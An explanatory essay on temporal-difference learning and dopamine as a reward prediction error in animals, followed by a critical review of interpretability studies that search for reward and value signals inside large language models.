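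The margin needs some care, because doubling every number in a layer doubles the distance without making the two classes any easier to tell apart. Kumar and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activity before measuring it. In their simulated network they also used a ratio that corrects for the spread within each class:

J = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activities of the two classes along the direction that best separates them, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances around those averages. If each variance is 0.5, J is 1 when the averages are 1 apart and 9 when they are 3 apart. A decoder might classify a small set of test examples perfectly at both stages, but it would stay accurate under much more noise at the later one. Doubling all the activity leaves J unchanged.

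Such measures would be useful when developers train an existing model for a new task. Holton and colleagues' results suggest that a network learns a new task quickly if it shares a plane of activity with an old one, but that this puts the old task at risk. A developer could measure the angle between the two tasks' planes partway through training and test the old task before much damage is done. Developers of large language models are well placed to test whether this relation, found in small linear networks, holds for their models, because they can return to an earlier checkpoint and train it again with one thing changed. Rubruck and colleagues could freeze a layer in their networks to see whether a changing representation was responsible for an effect, which they could not do with the 1,027 people in their study.

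## Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

Liebana and colleagues treated dopamine in their mice as a teaching signal, as many neuroscientists have for about thirty years. The idea comes from an algorithm that computer scientists wrote to train machines. Researchers have since tested it as a hypothesis about the brain, using recordings, drugs and stimulation, but they still disagree about what dopamine does.

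### An error made from two predictions

Rewards often arrive long after the event that made them likely. A program learning a game could wait until the end, add up the points, and only then revise its predictions. Temporal-difference learning revises them at every step. The program stores a value, V, for each situation, s, which is the reward it can expect from that situation onward. When it moves from s to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r on the way, it calculates the temporal-difference error

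δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and corrects the old value by a fraction of that error:

new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

The learning rate, α, scales the correction. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when the reward plus the discounted new prediction is greater than the old prediction.

Suppose a tone comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, so there is no discounting. All values start at 0, and the value of the time before the tone stays at 0 because the tone comes without warning. On the third trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

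| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the juice is due | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, juice | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, juice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3, no juice | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, so the error is 1 and the value of the tone rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second, the learner expects 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. On the third, the learner expects 0.75 and gets nothing, so the error is −0.75. If the juice had kept coming, the error at the juice would have kept halving while the error at the tone approached 1.

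The algorithm can also learn before the reward arrives in a trial. If a light comes before the tone, the light's value doesn't change on the first trial, because the tone is still worth 0. On the second trial, the tone raises the prediction from 0 to 0.5, and this error of 0.5 raises the light's value to 0.25 before the juice appears. Over many trials, value spreads backwards along a chain of events, although each correction uses only two neighbouring predictions.

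### The same pattern in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received small rewards such as fruit juice. In this kind of experiment, a fine electrode picks up the firing of a single cell. Schultz (2015) reviews such work in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* and puts the number of cells studied in the thousands. An unexpected drop of juice made many of the cells fire a short burst. After a monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice had little effect. If the juice failed to come, the cells' firing rate fell below normal at about the time the juice was due.

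These are the three kinds of error in the table. The pause is the most informative, because the monkey sees, hears and tastes nothing new at that moment, so a cell that responded only to pleasant or striking events would not react. The pause requires the brain to predict both the reward and when it will come. The size of the pause matches the size of the error less exactly, because dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest and their rate can't fall much further.

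According to *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning in the late 1980s, while neuroscientists were struggling to make sense of dopamine neurons. In the mid-1990s, researchers who knew both fields noticed that the algorithm matched recordings of these neurons. The match is more impressive because nobody had adjusted the algorithm to fit dopamine. But its inventors worked in close contact with research on animal learning, a tradition that goes back to Pavlov's dogs, so the algorithm's resemblance to animal behaviour is less surprising than its match with the firing of particular cells.

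### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

The standard algorithm learns an average. If a reward is 0 or 10 with even odds, the prediction ends up near 5, the same as for a reward that is always 5. In distributional reinforcement learning, a program learns many predictions that together describe the range of possible rewards. In one simple version, the predictors differ only in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises.

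Let a predictor multiply positive errors by α⁺ and negative errors by α⁻. When the rewards are 0 and 10 at even odds, its average correction is

½α⁺(10 − V) − ½α⁻V

The prediction settles where this is zero, at V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). A predictor that weights good surprises four times as heavily as bad ones settles at 8, one that weights them equally settles at 5, and one that weights bad surprises four times as heavily as good ones settles at 2. If a reward of 5 then arrives, their errors are −3, 0 and 3, so the same reward is worse than the first predictor expected and better than the third expected. If the reward had always been 5, all three would have settled at 5, so the spread between their predictions reflects uncertainty about the reward.

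This change greatly improved game-playing programs, and researchers at DeepMind wondered whether the brain used it too. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested the idea on recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made from mice. On each trial a mouse received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The researchers estimated each dopamine neuron's reversal point, the amount above which its firing increased rather than decreased. In the standard theory all cells share one reversal point, apart from noise.

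Dopamine cells responded differently to the same reward. A drop of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 of 40 cells and significantly lowered it in 10. Each cell's reversal point, the reward size at which its response switches from a decrease to an increase, was consistent across trials. Reversal points calculated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half (a correlation of 0.58), so noise doesn't explain the differences. Differences between animals don't explain them either, because in the mouse with the most recorded cells, firing rose in 6 of 16 cells and fell in 5. In another task, one smell signalled a 50 percent chance of reward. Ten of 31 cells responded to it almost as they did to a smell that signalled a 90 percent chance, and nine responded more as they did to one that signalled a 10 percent chance. Chance would produce about three such cells in all.

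Different reversal points could have other causes, but the theory also predicts, more specifically, that cells which respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones have higher reversal points, as the predictor with weights of 4:1 does. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation, including within the best-recorded mouse alone. The theory came from machine learning, and this test could have contradicted it. But the recordings already existed, and the analysis left out the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when firing rose for every reward size. Other researchers have explained the same data differently, some without any code for probabilities.

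Muller, Butler and colleagues have since found the pattern in a second species. Their paper, *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024), describes two macaques that chose between pictures with different chances of reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in learning and decisions, 41 of 213 neurons responded like reward prediction errors. The differences between these neurons' reversal points were consistent, even across two sets of pictures, and again correlated with how each neuron weighted good and bad surprises. The correlations were about 0.4, which leaves most of the variation between cells unexplained. In another task, the value of the pictures kept changing, so the researchers could observe learning. Some cells' predictions rose quickly after good outcomes and fell slowly after bad ones, and others did the reverse.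 Two neighbouring regions provided little evidence either way, perhaps because few of their cells signalled prediction errors.

A more direct test is whether the brain distinguishes a gamble from a certain reward with the same average. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues trained mice on smells that predicted either 4 microlitres of water every time or an even chance of 2 or 6. Predictors with weights of 4:1, 1:1 and 1:4 would all settle at 4 for the certain reward, but at 5.2, 4 and 2.8 for the gamble. The mice licked equally in anticipation of both, but population activity across 13,997 neurons recorded in the striatum, the main target of dopamine, differed between them. The gamble and the certain reward each had two smells, and a decoder trained to tell them apart using one pair of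 smells did better than chance on the other pair, which it couldn't have done by recognising smells.

Lowet and colleagues also measured two kinds of striatal cell separately. Cells with D1 dopamine receptors mainly reflected the upper end of the range of rewards, and cells with D2 receptors the lower end. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine supply, the activity patterns for the range became disordered but those for the average survived. This supports a role for dopamine in learning about the range. It is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the older theory, in which the brain uses dopamine to learn the average, unless other brain areas can supply that information. Daniel McNamee and colleagues recently studied the timing of rewards as well as their amount. According to Neuroscience News, they found that when rewards usually came late, dopamine neurons became more sensitive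 to rewards further in the future, while the relatively optimistic cells stayed optimistic.

### A circuit that subtracts the recent past

None of this explains how dopamine neurons get their error signal. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Uchida's laboratory, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) traced the signal to a loop between two kinds of cell. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and D1 cells there influence the dopamine neurons in return.

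Natural rewards affect the whole brain, so Campbell and colleagues replaced them with light. They made the dopamine fibres in one part of the accumbens sensitive to light and stimulated them after a particular smell, at a strength matched to a drop of water. With training, dopamine began to rise at the smell, the response to the expected stimulation shrank, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation didn't come. Both the rise at the smell and the dip were small, about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water. D1 cells became more active after the smell and stayed more active during the wait for the stimulation, as a prediction of reward should, while the activity of D2 cells didn't change.

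The researchers then took mice without such training and stimulated the D1 cells directly, in seven patterns. With a steady train of pulses, the dopamine neurons fired a burst at the start, fell slightly below their normal rate during the train, and dipped further when the pulses stopped. A slow upward ramp produced only a small rise, followed by a large dip at the end. The formula gives the same shape. If value goes from 0 to 1, stays there for a step and returns to 0, and γ is 0.9, the errors are 0.9, −0.1 and −1.

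The burst and the delayed inhibition together perform the subtraction. D1 activity first excites the dopamine neurons and a moment later inhibits them, so at any time their firing reflects current input minus recent input. The initial burst is surprising because D1 cells are inhibitory. They probably silence other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, but nobody has identified the exact route.

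If the inhibition outweighs the burst, constant input leaves the dopamine neurons slightly below their normal rate, which corresponds to a γ below 1. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward two seconds away would have 28 percent of its immediate value. Earlier estimates from mice doing a task were 0.56 and about 0.9. The balance between burst and inhibition might therefore help explain why some individuals are more impatient than others, though no one has yet linked this balance to the choices animals make.

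An experiment with real water suggests that the loop also matters outside these artificial conditions. The researchers used a drug to silence the same part of the accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after a smell. The dopamine response to the smell fell, the response to the expected water rose sharply, and the response to unexpected water stayed the same. This is what should happen if the drug removes part of the prediction. In the tone example, lowering the tone's learned value from 1 to 0.4 would lower the error at the tone from 1 to 0.4 and raise the error at the juice from 0 to 0.6.

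In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a report for The Transmitter, Mesa (2026) writes that Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham thought the result showed that reward learning need not involve higher-order computation, but wanted evidence that stimulation changes choices as well as facial movements. There is some evidence that stimulating the dopamine neurons themselves changes choices. *Midbrain dopamine activity produces regionally localized decision substrates* (Pan Vazquez, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice kept adjusting their choices to earn dopamine stimulation paired with a sound. Stimulating the D1 cells in untrained mice showed that the circuit can turn a value-like input into an error, but not how much of an animal's ordinary learning depends on this. Uchida told Mesa that other mechanisms support reward learning too.

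### Causes, learning rates and information without value

Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed that dopamine neurons signal whether an event is causally related to a recent one. A temporal-difference learner predicts what will follow the tone, whereas a learner in his model looks back from the juice and works out whether the tone preceded it more often than chance would explain. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in a simple experiment because the tone predicts the juice well and could plausibly cause it. Namboodiri told Mesa that the new circuit findings do not "totally rule out" his model, which also involves a difference between the values of the present and previous states.

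Extra rewards can help to distinguish Namboodiri's model from a temporal-difference model. When experimenters gave mice extra rewards without a signal, the dopamine response to the original cue shrank. The response did not shrink when a different cue signalled the extra rewards. These results conflict with Namboodiri's model, but a temporal-difference model can account for them. Unsignalled rewards give value to the waiting time between trials. If waiting has a value of 0.3 and the original cue has a value of 1, the cue's arrival produces an error of only 0.7. When a different cue signals the extra rewards, that cue gains the value instead. But this explanation works only if the modeller treats the waiting time as a situation with its own value. Researchers have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a situation, which makes the temporal-difference account harder to refute than its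 short formula suggests.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, depart further from the standard theory. In their account, dopamine sets how much an animal learns from a trial, and a different signal determines the direction of the change. In the update rule above, dopamine would correspond to α rather than δ. They followed nine thirsty mice from the first trials of a task in which a tone preceded sweetened water, and tracked licking, whisker and body movements, and pupil size. The mice learned to collect the water more promptly. A model that adjusted behaviour directly, without first learning values, fitted this improvement better than a comparable model that learned values.

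The dopamine recordings also conflicted with the standard theory. Over about 800 trials, the response to the tone grew, but the response to the water did not fall significantly, although the theory predicts that it should as the reward becomes predictable. Mice whose dopamine responses differed at the outset later differed in the behaviour they learned, but not in the strength of their dopamine response to the tone. When Coddington and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at natural strength, several of the effects contradicted value learning and fitted their model. In simulations, the model also performed worse when its dopamine-like signal carried the error instead of the learning rate, but the opposite might be true of a model built around value. The results from live mice are stronger evidence, though they concern early learning, while much of the classic evidence comes from animals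 that already knew the task.

Dopamine neurons have also responded to movement, threats and an animal's confidence in a decision. In *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) examined whether temporal-difference errors could explain such responses. Their 22 mice judged which of two smells dominated a mixture and went left or right for water. Dopamine fibre activity seemed to reflect the smell's value, then the mouse's confidence, then the reward. A model with only a temporal-difference error reproduced most of this pattern. A mouse that has just made an easy choice has good reason to expect water, so a change in expected reward can look like a signal of confidence.

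The signals still differed between regions. In the dorsomedial striatum they also depended on the direction of the animal's movement, and in the dorsolateral striatum they lacked the usual dip after a disappointing reward. Simulations in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* suggest that the dip may be missing because cells that supply the dorsolateral striatum consistently underestimate rewards, so that even a fully expected reward registers as better than predicted.

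Animals also learn associations that have no value at the time. A rat may learn that a tone precedes a light when neither leads to food. If the light later predicts food, the rat may respond to the tone as well. An error about reward could not have driven the initial learning, because there was no reward to predict. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025), a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, examines dopamine's role in this kind of learning. If dopamine contributes to it, either the dopamine signal must carry more than a single number for how much better or worse an outcome was than expected, or different dopamine neurons must carry different errors.

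### Error signals for single neurons

In the standard theory, dopamine sends roughly the same signal to many cells. This is an inefficient way to train a large network, because some cells should become more active and others less. Gradient descent avoids the problem by computing a separate correction for each weight. It has been hard to test whether brains do anything similar, because researchers rarely know whether a given neuron should become more or less active.

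Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this by deciding themselves how each neuron would affect the task. The work comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory, and according to MIT, *Nature* published it in February 2026. The researchers picked eight or ten neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex and randomly divided them into two groups, P+ and P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. When the pattern reached the target angle, the mouse got sugar water.

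Suppose the P+ and P− groups have four cells each, the P+ average is 1 higher than the P− average, and the target difference is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent would push each P+ cell up in proportion to (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and each P− cell down by the same amount. Pushing all eight cells equally would leave the difference at 1. A learner with one shared signal could still succeed by trying random variations and keeping those that lead to reward, but that takes longer.

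The researchers looked for separate signals in the dendrites. They measured calcium, which rises with activity, near the cell body and further out along the main dendrite. Calcium usually rose in both places together, so the researchers calculated how much larger or smaller each dendritic event was than expected from the event near the cell body. When the error on the screen was shrinking, dendritic events were relatively large in P+ cells and relatively small in P− cells. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice, although the P+ and P− cells were mixed together in the same patch of brain.

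To test whether the mice needed these signals, Francioni and colleagues activated inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and learning suffered. But activating these cells also made calcium events less frequent overall, so the mice may have lost more than a teaching signal. The researchers don't know how far the dendritic activity serves as a teaching signal rather than as part of the ongoing computation, or where it comes from.

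The signals also differ from textbook gradient descent because they followed the change in the error rather than its size. An error that falls from 4 to 3 changes by the same amount as one that falls from 2 to 1, but their gradients differ. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes that feedback between cortical areas, controlled by several types of inhibitory cell, delivers neuron-specific errors to dendrites. The experiment is good evidence that some cortical neurons receive information suited to their own role in a task, but many learning rules besides gradient descent would produce such information.

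### Using the dopamine research on artificial networks

An unexpected reward produces a positive temporal-difference error, but it is also a good moment to learn quickly and a good reason to look for a cause, so a burst of dopamine recorded at that moment fits several accounts. Stimulation can show that dopamine has an effect, but the effect depends on the strength of the stimulation and may not be learning. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that bursts of dopamine also drive behaviour directly. An animal that licks more during stimulation may therefore have learned nothing. To test for learning, the researcher has to check whether the change persists on later trials without stimulation.

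Dabney and Kurth-Nelson wrote of their dopamine results that finding distributional learning in the brain "validates" the method and gives more confidence that AI research is on the right track. The brain data add little to the case for the method. It had already raised scores on Atari games, and that result doesn't depend on how mouse brains work. The match is more useful for neuroscience, because it led neuroscientists to compare reversal points between cells.

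Temporal-difference training, like ordinary training, calculates the error, δ, outside the network, so nothing inside has to represent it. Looking for δ inside a network makes more sense when the network has to adjust to rewards during a task while its weights stay fixed. Any updating then has to happen through changes in its activity, and a unit might carry something like δ, though the network could also solve the problem another way.

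The disputes over dopamine help in such a search because they show which alternatives a researcher has to exclude. One alternative is that a unit follows the size of the surprise regardless of sign, rather than δ. On the second trial in the table, when the juice arrives, both quantities are 0.5. On the third, when the juice is missing, δ is −0.75 and the size of the surprise is 0.75. A researcher who tests only unexpected rewards therefore can't tell which of the two a unit follows. In a network, a researcher can calculate both for every trial, along with the value and the best learning rate, and compare each with the unit's activity. The researcher can then alter that activity to see whether later predictions move in the right direction. These tests don't depend on which account of dopamine is correct.

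## Looking for reward signals inside language models

A language model can learn during a conversation while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt gives a few examples of a made-up rule, the model often applies the rule to a new case, because the examples are still in the text it is processing. When the prompt also reports rewards, the task resembles the one an animal faces in a dopamine experiment, and the model's units might carry a temporal-difference error, which is the change in predicted reward plus any reward just received.

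### A two-step game in a prompt

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for such an error in Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The model played a game described in text. In each round it chose "Left" or "Right", saw an apple or an orange, chose again and received points. The first choice earned no points but determined which rewards the second could bring. The researchers ran 100 games of 30 rounds and made the choices in the first seven rounds random so that the model would see some of the possibilities. Llama 3 70B often learned the best pair of choices, while the smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near chance.

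They then compared Llama's choices with those of three simple learners. A Q-learner stores a value for every action in every situation and corrects it with a temporal-difference error. A short-sighted version uses only the immediate reward, and a repeater does whatever it has done most often before. Each learner assigns a probability p to every choice Llama made, and the sum of −ln p over those choices is its negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better fit. The Q-learner scored 2729, the short-sighted learner 2864 and the repeater 5745. If these scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, the Q-learner gave a typical choice a probability of about 55 percent, and the short-sighted learner about 54. With so many choices, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but other kinds of learner might fit just as well or better.

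Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the model's 80 blocks. This output is the residual stream, a list of numbers that every block reads and adds to. They included games in which the rewards or the effects of the first choice changed halfway, because such changes produce large errors. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's error, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best match from many features in 80 blocks.

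The interventions are more informative. When the researchers switched the feature off before each choice, Llama earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Multiplying the feature by −10 made features in later blocks match the values and errors less closely. As a control, they switched off the feature in block 34 that had the lowest correlation with the error, and the model's choices fitted Q-learning as well as before. This control is weak because a feature that is rarely active also has a low correlation, and switching it off does nothing. A better control would be a feature that is as active as the original one but unrelated to the error.

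### Another learner's rewards, and no rewards at all

Two further tasks make it less clear that these features have anything to do with rewards for Llama itself. In one, the prompt recorded a Q-learner's moves through a grid of 25 squares, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any other square. Llama predicted the moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was using the rewards. Some features correlated at 0.75 or more with the Q-learner's errors, and switching off four of them clearly worsened the predictions, while switching off control features made little difference. But the Q-learner received these rewards, and Llama could have tracked the errors only to predict the text, without being rewarded itself.

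In the other task, which had no rewards, the prompt was a list of words from a random walk through a network of 15 nodes, arranged in three groups of five. The successor representation of such a network records, for each node, how often a learner expects to visit each of the other nodes, with later visits counting less. A learner can acquire it using temporal-difference errors, with visits in place of rewards. Demircan and colleagues found features that correlated with these errors at up to 0.60. The highest correlation with a simpler measure of surprise, based only on the probability of the next word, was 0.18.

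Switching off the best-matching feature, in block 64, reduced the accuracy of Llama's next-word predictions from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. Each node had four neighbours, so a perfect predictor would be right about a quarter of the time. The correlation with the error soon recovered in later blocks, so other parts of the network must have carried the same information. "An error in predicting the future" therefore describes the features across all three tasks better than "a reward signal". Demircan and colleagues used one model, trained new autoencoders for each task, and did not trace the circuit that produces the features.

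### A probe for expected success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) compare language models with the brain more directly. They report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in models that solve mathematics problems. Their "neurons" are single units of the residual stream. Many of their experiments use versions of Qwen 2.5 that were further trained with rewards for correct answers.

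They first trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to read all the units in one layer and output V, a prediction of the reward. The reward comes only at the end and is 1 if the model's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training minimises the sum of the squared temporal-difference errors, so each prediction moves towards the next one and the last moves towards the actual reward. The discount factor is 0.99999 in the current version, so discounting has almost no effect.

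The researchers then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Next they removed units from the probe's input without retraining it, starting with those that had the smallest outgoing weights in the probe. The AUC stayed about the same, and sometimes rose slightly, even with 99 percent of the units gone. The remaining units are the "value neurons". Xu and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and in science, coding and instruction-following tasks as well as mathematics.

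Predictions made before the model answers are only modestly accurate, however. In one test, Xu and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and applied it to the easier word problems of GSM8K. The probe's AUC was 0.692, compared with 0.640 for the model's stated confidence and 0.661 for question length alone. Much of the probe's signal at this point could therefore reflect how hard the question looks. On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the last token of a finished answer, but by then the probe could draw on the model's reasoning.

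The pruning test shows that 1 percent of the units are enough for the prediction. The other 99 percent might contain the same information, which could be checked by training a new probe on only those units. Unless that probe fails, the pruning test shows only that the original probe can work with few units, not that the information is sparse in the model.

### The search for "dopamine neurons"

Suppose V is 0.3 after the question, rises to 0.8 when the model finds the key step, and the answer turns out right. The errors are 0.5 and 0.2. If V starts at 0.9, falls to 0.2 after a slip, and the answer is wrong, the errors are −0.7 and −0.2. A unit that behaves like a dopamine neuron should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

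In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 units in each layer that best fitted this description and used unit 1517 in layer 5 as an example. In one problem, its activation peaked around the 300th token, when the model reached a key conclusion, and again near the final answer. In another, its activation fell between the 400th and 600th tokens, when the model made a mistake. The unit was also among the 50 selected on a second set of problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was mainly case studies.

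The current version adds a second probe, which reads a layer's average activity over a paragraph and predicts the error. Xu and colleagues kept only steps with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the rank correlation between prediction and error, averaged over all layers, was 0.281, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in rank. The correlation was lower with cut-offs of 0.1 (0.152) and 0.4 (0.193). Single layers may do much better, but the average doesn't suggest a strong signal throughout the network.

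The error also comes from the value probe, which reads the same network. A unit that contributes to V will tend to change when V changes, and could match the error for that reason alone. Schultz's monkey experiments avoided this problem because the experimenter controlled the juice and knew when it was unexpected. Researchers can get a similarly independent measure for a language model by having it finish the same partial solution many times. If 6 of 20 attempts succeed when started just before a paragraph, and 16 of 20 succeed when started just after it, the paragraph raised the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8.

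Xu and colleagues also tested whether the two sets of units are connected. When they zeroed the top 20 percent of "value neurons" in earlier layers, the peaks and troughs of unit 1517 moved, while zeroing a random 20 percent had little effect. We would expect this result if the units formed a reward system, but also if the zeroed units mattered a lot to the network for some other reason, since serious damage to earlier layers changes most of what happens in later ones.

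The researchers used the second probe to score candidate reasoning steps and steer Llama 3.1 8B towards the higher-scoring ones. After training on MATH500, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K to 94.4 percent, compared with 90.7 percent both for the model's ordinary answers and for a search that chose at random. Implicit PRM, an existing method for scoring steps, reached 92.8 percent. So the probe detects something that predicts good steps, though the model itself may not use it.

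### What happens when the units are switched off

The most striking result comes from an ablation of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that solved 75.2 percent of the MATH500 problems. When Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1 percent of "value neurons" in a single layer, accuracy fell to 37.0 percent for layer 2, 13.6 for layer 3, 29.4 for layer 4 and 1.2 for layer 5. Zeroing a random 1 percent left accuracy at 74.6 percent on average. The damage was smaller on ARC, a set of science questions, where zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 82.2 to 66.2 percent.

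The selected units clearly matter, but perhaps not because they encode value. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to add and multiply, and would probably solve many easy problems, so an accuracy of 1.2 percent suggests wider damage. The smaller drop on ARC suggests that the network still partly works, at least with the layer 2 units off, but science questions may need much shorter answers than competition problems. If the damage gave each token a 1 percent chance of derailing the text, a 50-token answer would avoid this about 60 percent of the time, and a 400-token answer only 2 percent. Asking the damaged model to copy or translate a long passage would be a fairer comparison, because it takes many tokens but no judgement about whether a solution is going well.

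Some units also have much larger activations than others, and zeroing them can disrupt a network whatever they encode. Xu and colleagues compared their units in layer 2 with four kinds of extreme weights and activations known from earlier research. Removing any of these lowered accuracy on MATH500 by at most 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the "value neurons", so the known outliers don't account for the whole effect. Still, Xu and colleagues list large activations as an unresolved possible confound. A unit that normally stays near 50 changes far more when set to zero than one that stays near 1. Setting each unit to its average instead would remove only what varies between problems, and using control units with equally large activations would make the comparison stricter.

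Large activations could also explain some of the evidence that the "value neurons" are a stable part of the model. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the top 1 percent of units for GSM8K and the top 1 percent for ARC had about three quarters of their units in common (an intersection over union above 0.6). Units that encode value would produce such an overlap, but so would units with extreme activations, which tend to be the same ones whatever the text is about.

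### How far to trust a list of units

Xu and colleagues name stability as the other confound, because a probe trained on a new set of the model's answers might select different units. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but the acknowledgement doesn't describe its results.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a similar case. Earlier researchers had reported a small set of units, "H-neurons", whose activity predicts when a language model is making something up. Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and replicated the detection result. On trivia questions, a probe using 9 of 348,160 units distinguished reliably right answers from consistently wrong ones with an AUC of 0.811.

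The list of selected units was less reliable. Of the 22 units the probe selected for three sets of questions, 19 had correlations above 0.7 with units it left out. If two units carry nearly the same signal, a probe that is penalized for each unit it uses needs only one of them, and small variations in the data determine which one it selects. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and selected units again, the average overlap between the selected sets was only 0.45 to 0.69. A probe with a different penalty, one that spreads weight across similar units, ranked at most a quarter of the selected units near the top.

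Switching off the nine trivia units reduced accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random units from the same layers reduced it to 48.2 percent, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the selected units. Xu and colleagues' effect is far larger, and they select units differently, so the weaknesses of "H-neurons" don't necessarily apply to "value neurons". But the same checks could be used on value neurons too, and most are easy to run.

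Editing a unit can be useful even when the ranking of units is unstable. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits to single units that stop a model from repeating itself endlessly. Rankings of the units varied greatly between recordings of the same prompt, with average rank correlations of 0.056 in one model and 0.122 in another. The researchers therefore justified their edits by testing them on whole texts, including new ones, and comparing them with matched controls. Such tests can show that changing a unit works, even when another unit might have worked as well.

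### Teaching signals and readable variables

In the standard account, dopamine is a teaching signal that changes synapses, so a burst today affects what the animal does tomorrow. A Qwen model doesn't learn in this way while it solves a mathematics problem, because its weights are fixed. A unit whose activation rises after a good step doesn't train the model. It is at most a variable that a researcher can decode and that later layers may use, for instance to influence whether the model checks a result or carries on.

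Llama's two-step game is a harder case. The model learns during the game, and activity from earlier tokens remains available to later ones, so an error signal could change later choices without changing any weights. But the model could also learn without an error signal, because all the earlier rounds are still in the prompt. Suppose an action has earned 4 and 6 points and now earns 8. A learner that updates step by step starts with an estimate of 5, computes an error of 3, adds a third of it and gets 6. A model that averages the 4, 6 and 8 in the prompt also gets 6. Both would make the same choices, and both could contain a unit that represents the error of 3, but the estimate depends on that unit only in the first.

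A researcher could test whether the feature drives learning or is only a by-product by changing it once. After the points appear in round 10, the researcher would set the feature to its level for a large positive error, without changing the text or intervening in later rounds. If the feature drives learning, the model should choose the action from round 10 more often in the following rounds, and a larger change should have a larger effect. If it is a by-product, the change should not affect later choices, because the prompt still contains the true points. Demircan and colleagues switched their feature off before every choice, which mixes effects on learning with effects on choosing. Dopamine stimulation can have the same problem.

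### Reward, confidence and progress

In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0, so the expected reward equals the probability of being right, which most people would call confidence. Data from such a task can't show whether a unit represents expected reward or confidence.

Language models can also represent uncertainty for reasons unrelated to reward. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues describe "entropy neurons" that make a model less certain about the next token. These neurons have unusually large weights and act through the final rescaling of the model's activity, which lowers the scores of the possible tokens. Uncertainty about the next token differs from uncertainty about a final answer, but a model that has never received a reward can have both.

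A comparison with a model not trained with rewards supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues applied their method to the original Qwen 2.5 and to two versions trained with rewards. When the method selected 1 percent of units, the original's overlap with each trained version was about 0.28 to 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. Nearly half of the "value neurons" in the reward-trained versions were therefore also "value neurons" in the original. If the overlap isn't due to outliers, the reward training mostly used an estimate the original model already made, perhaps of how difficult a problem is.

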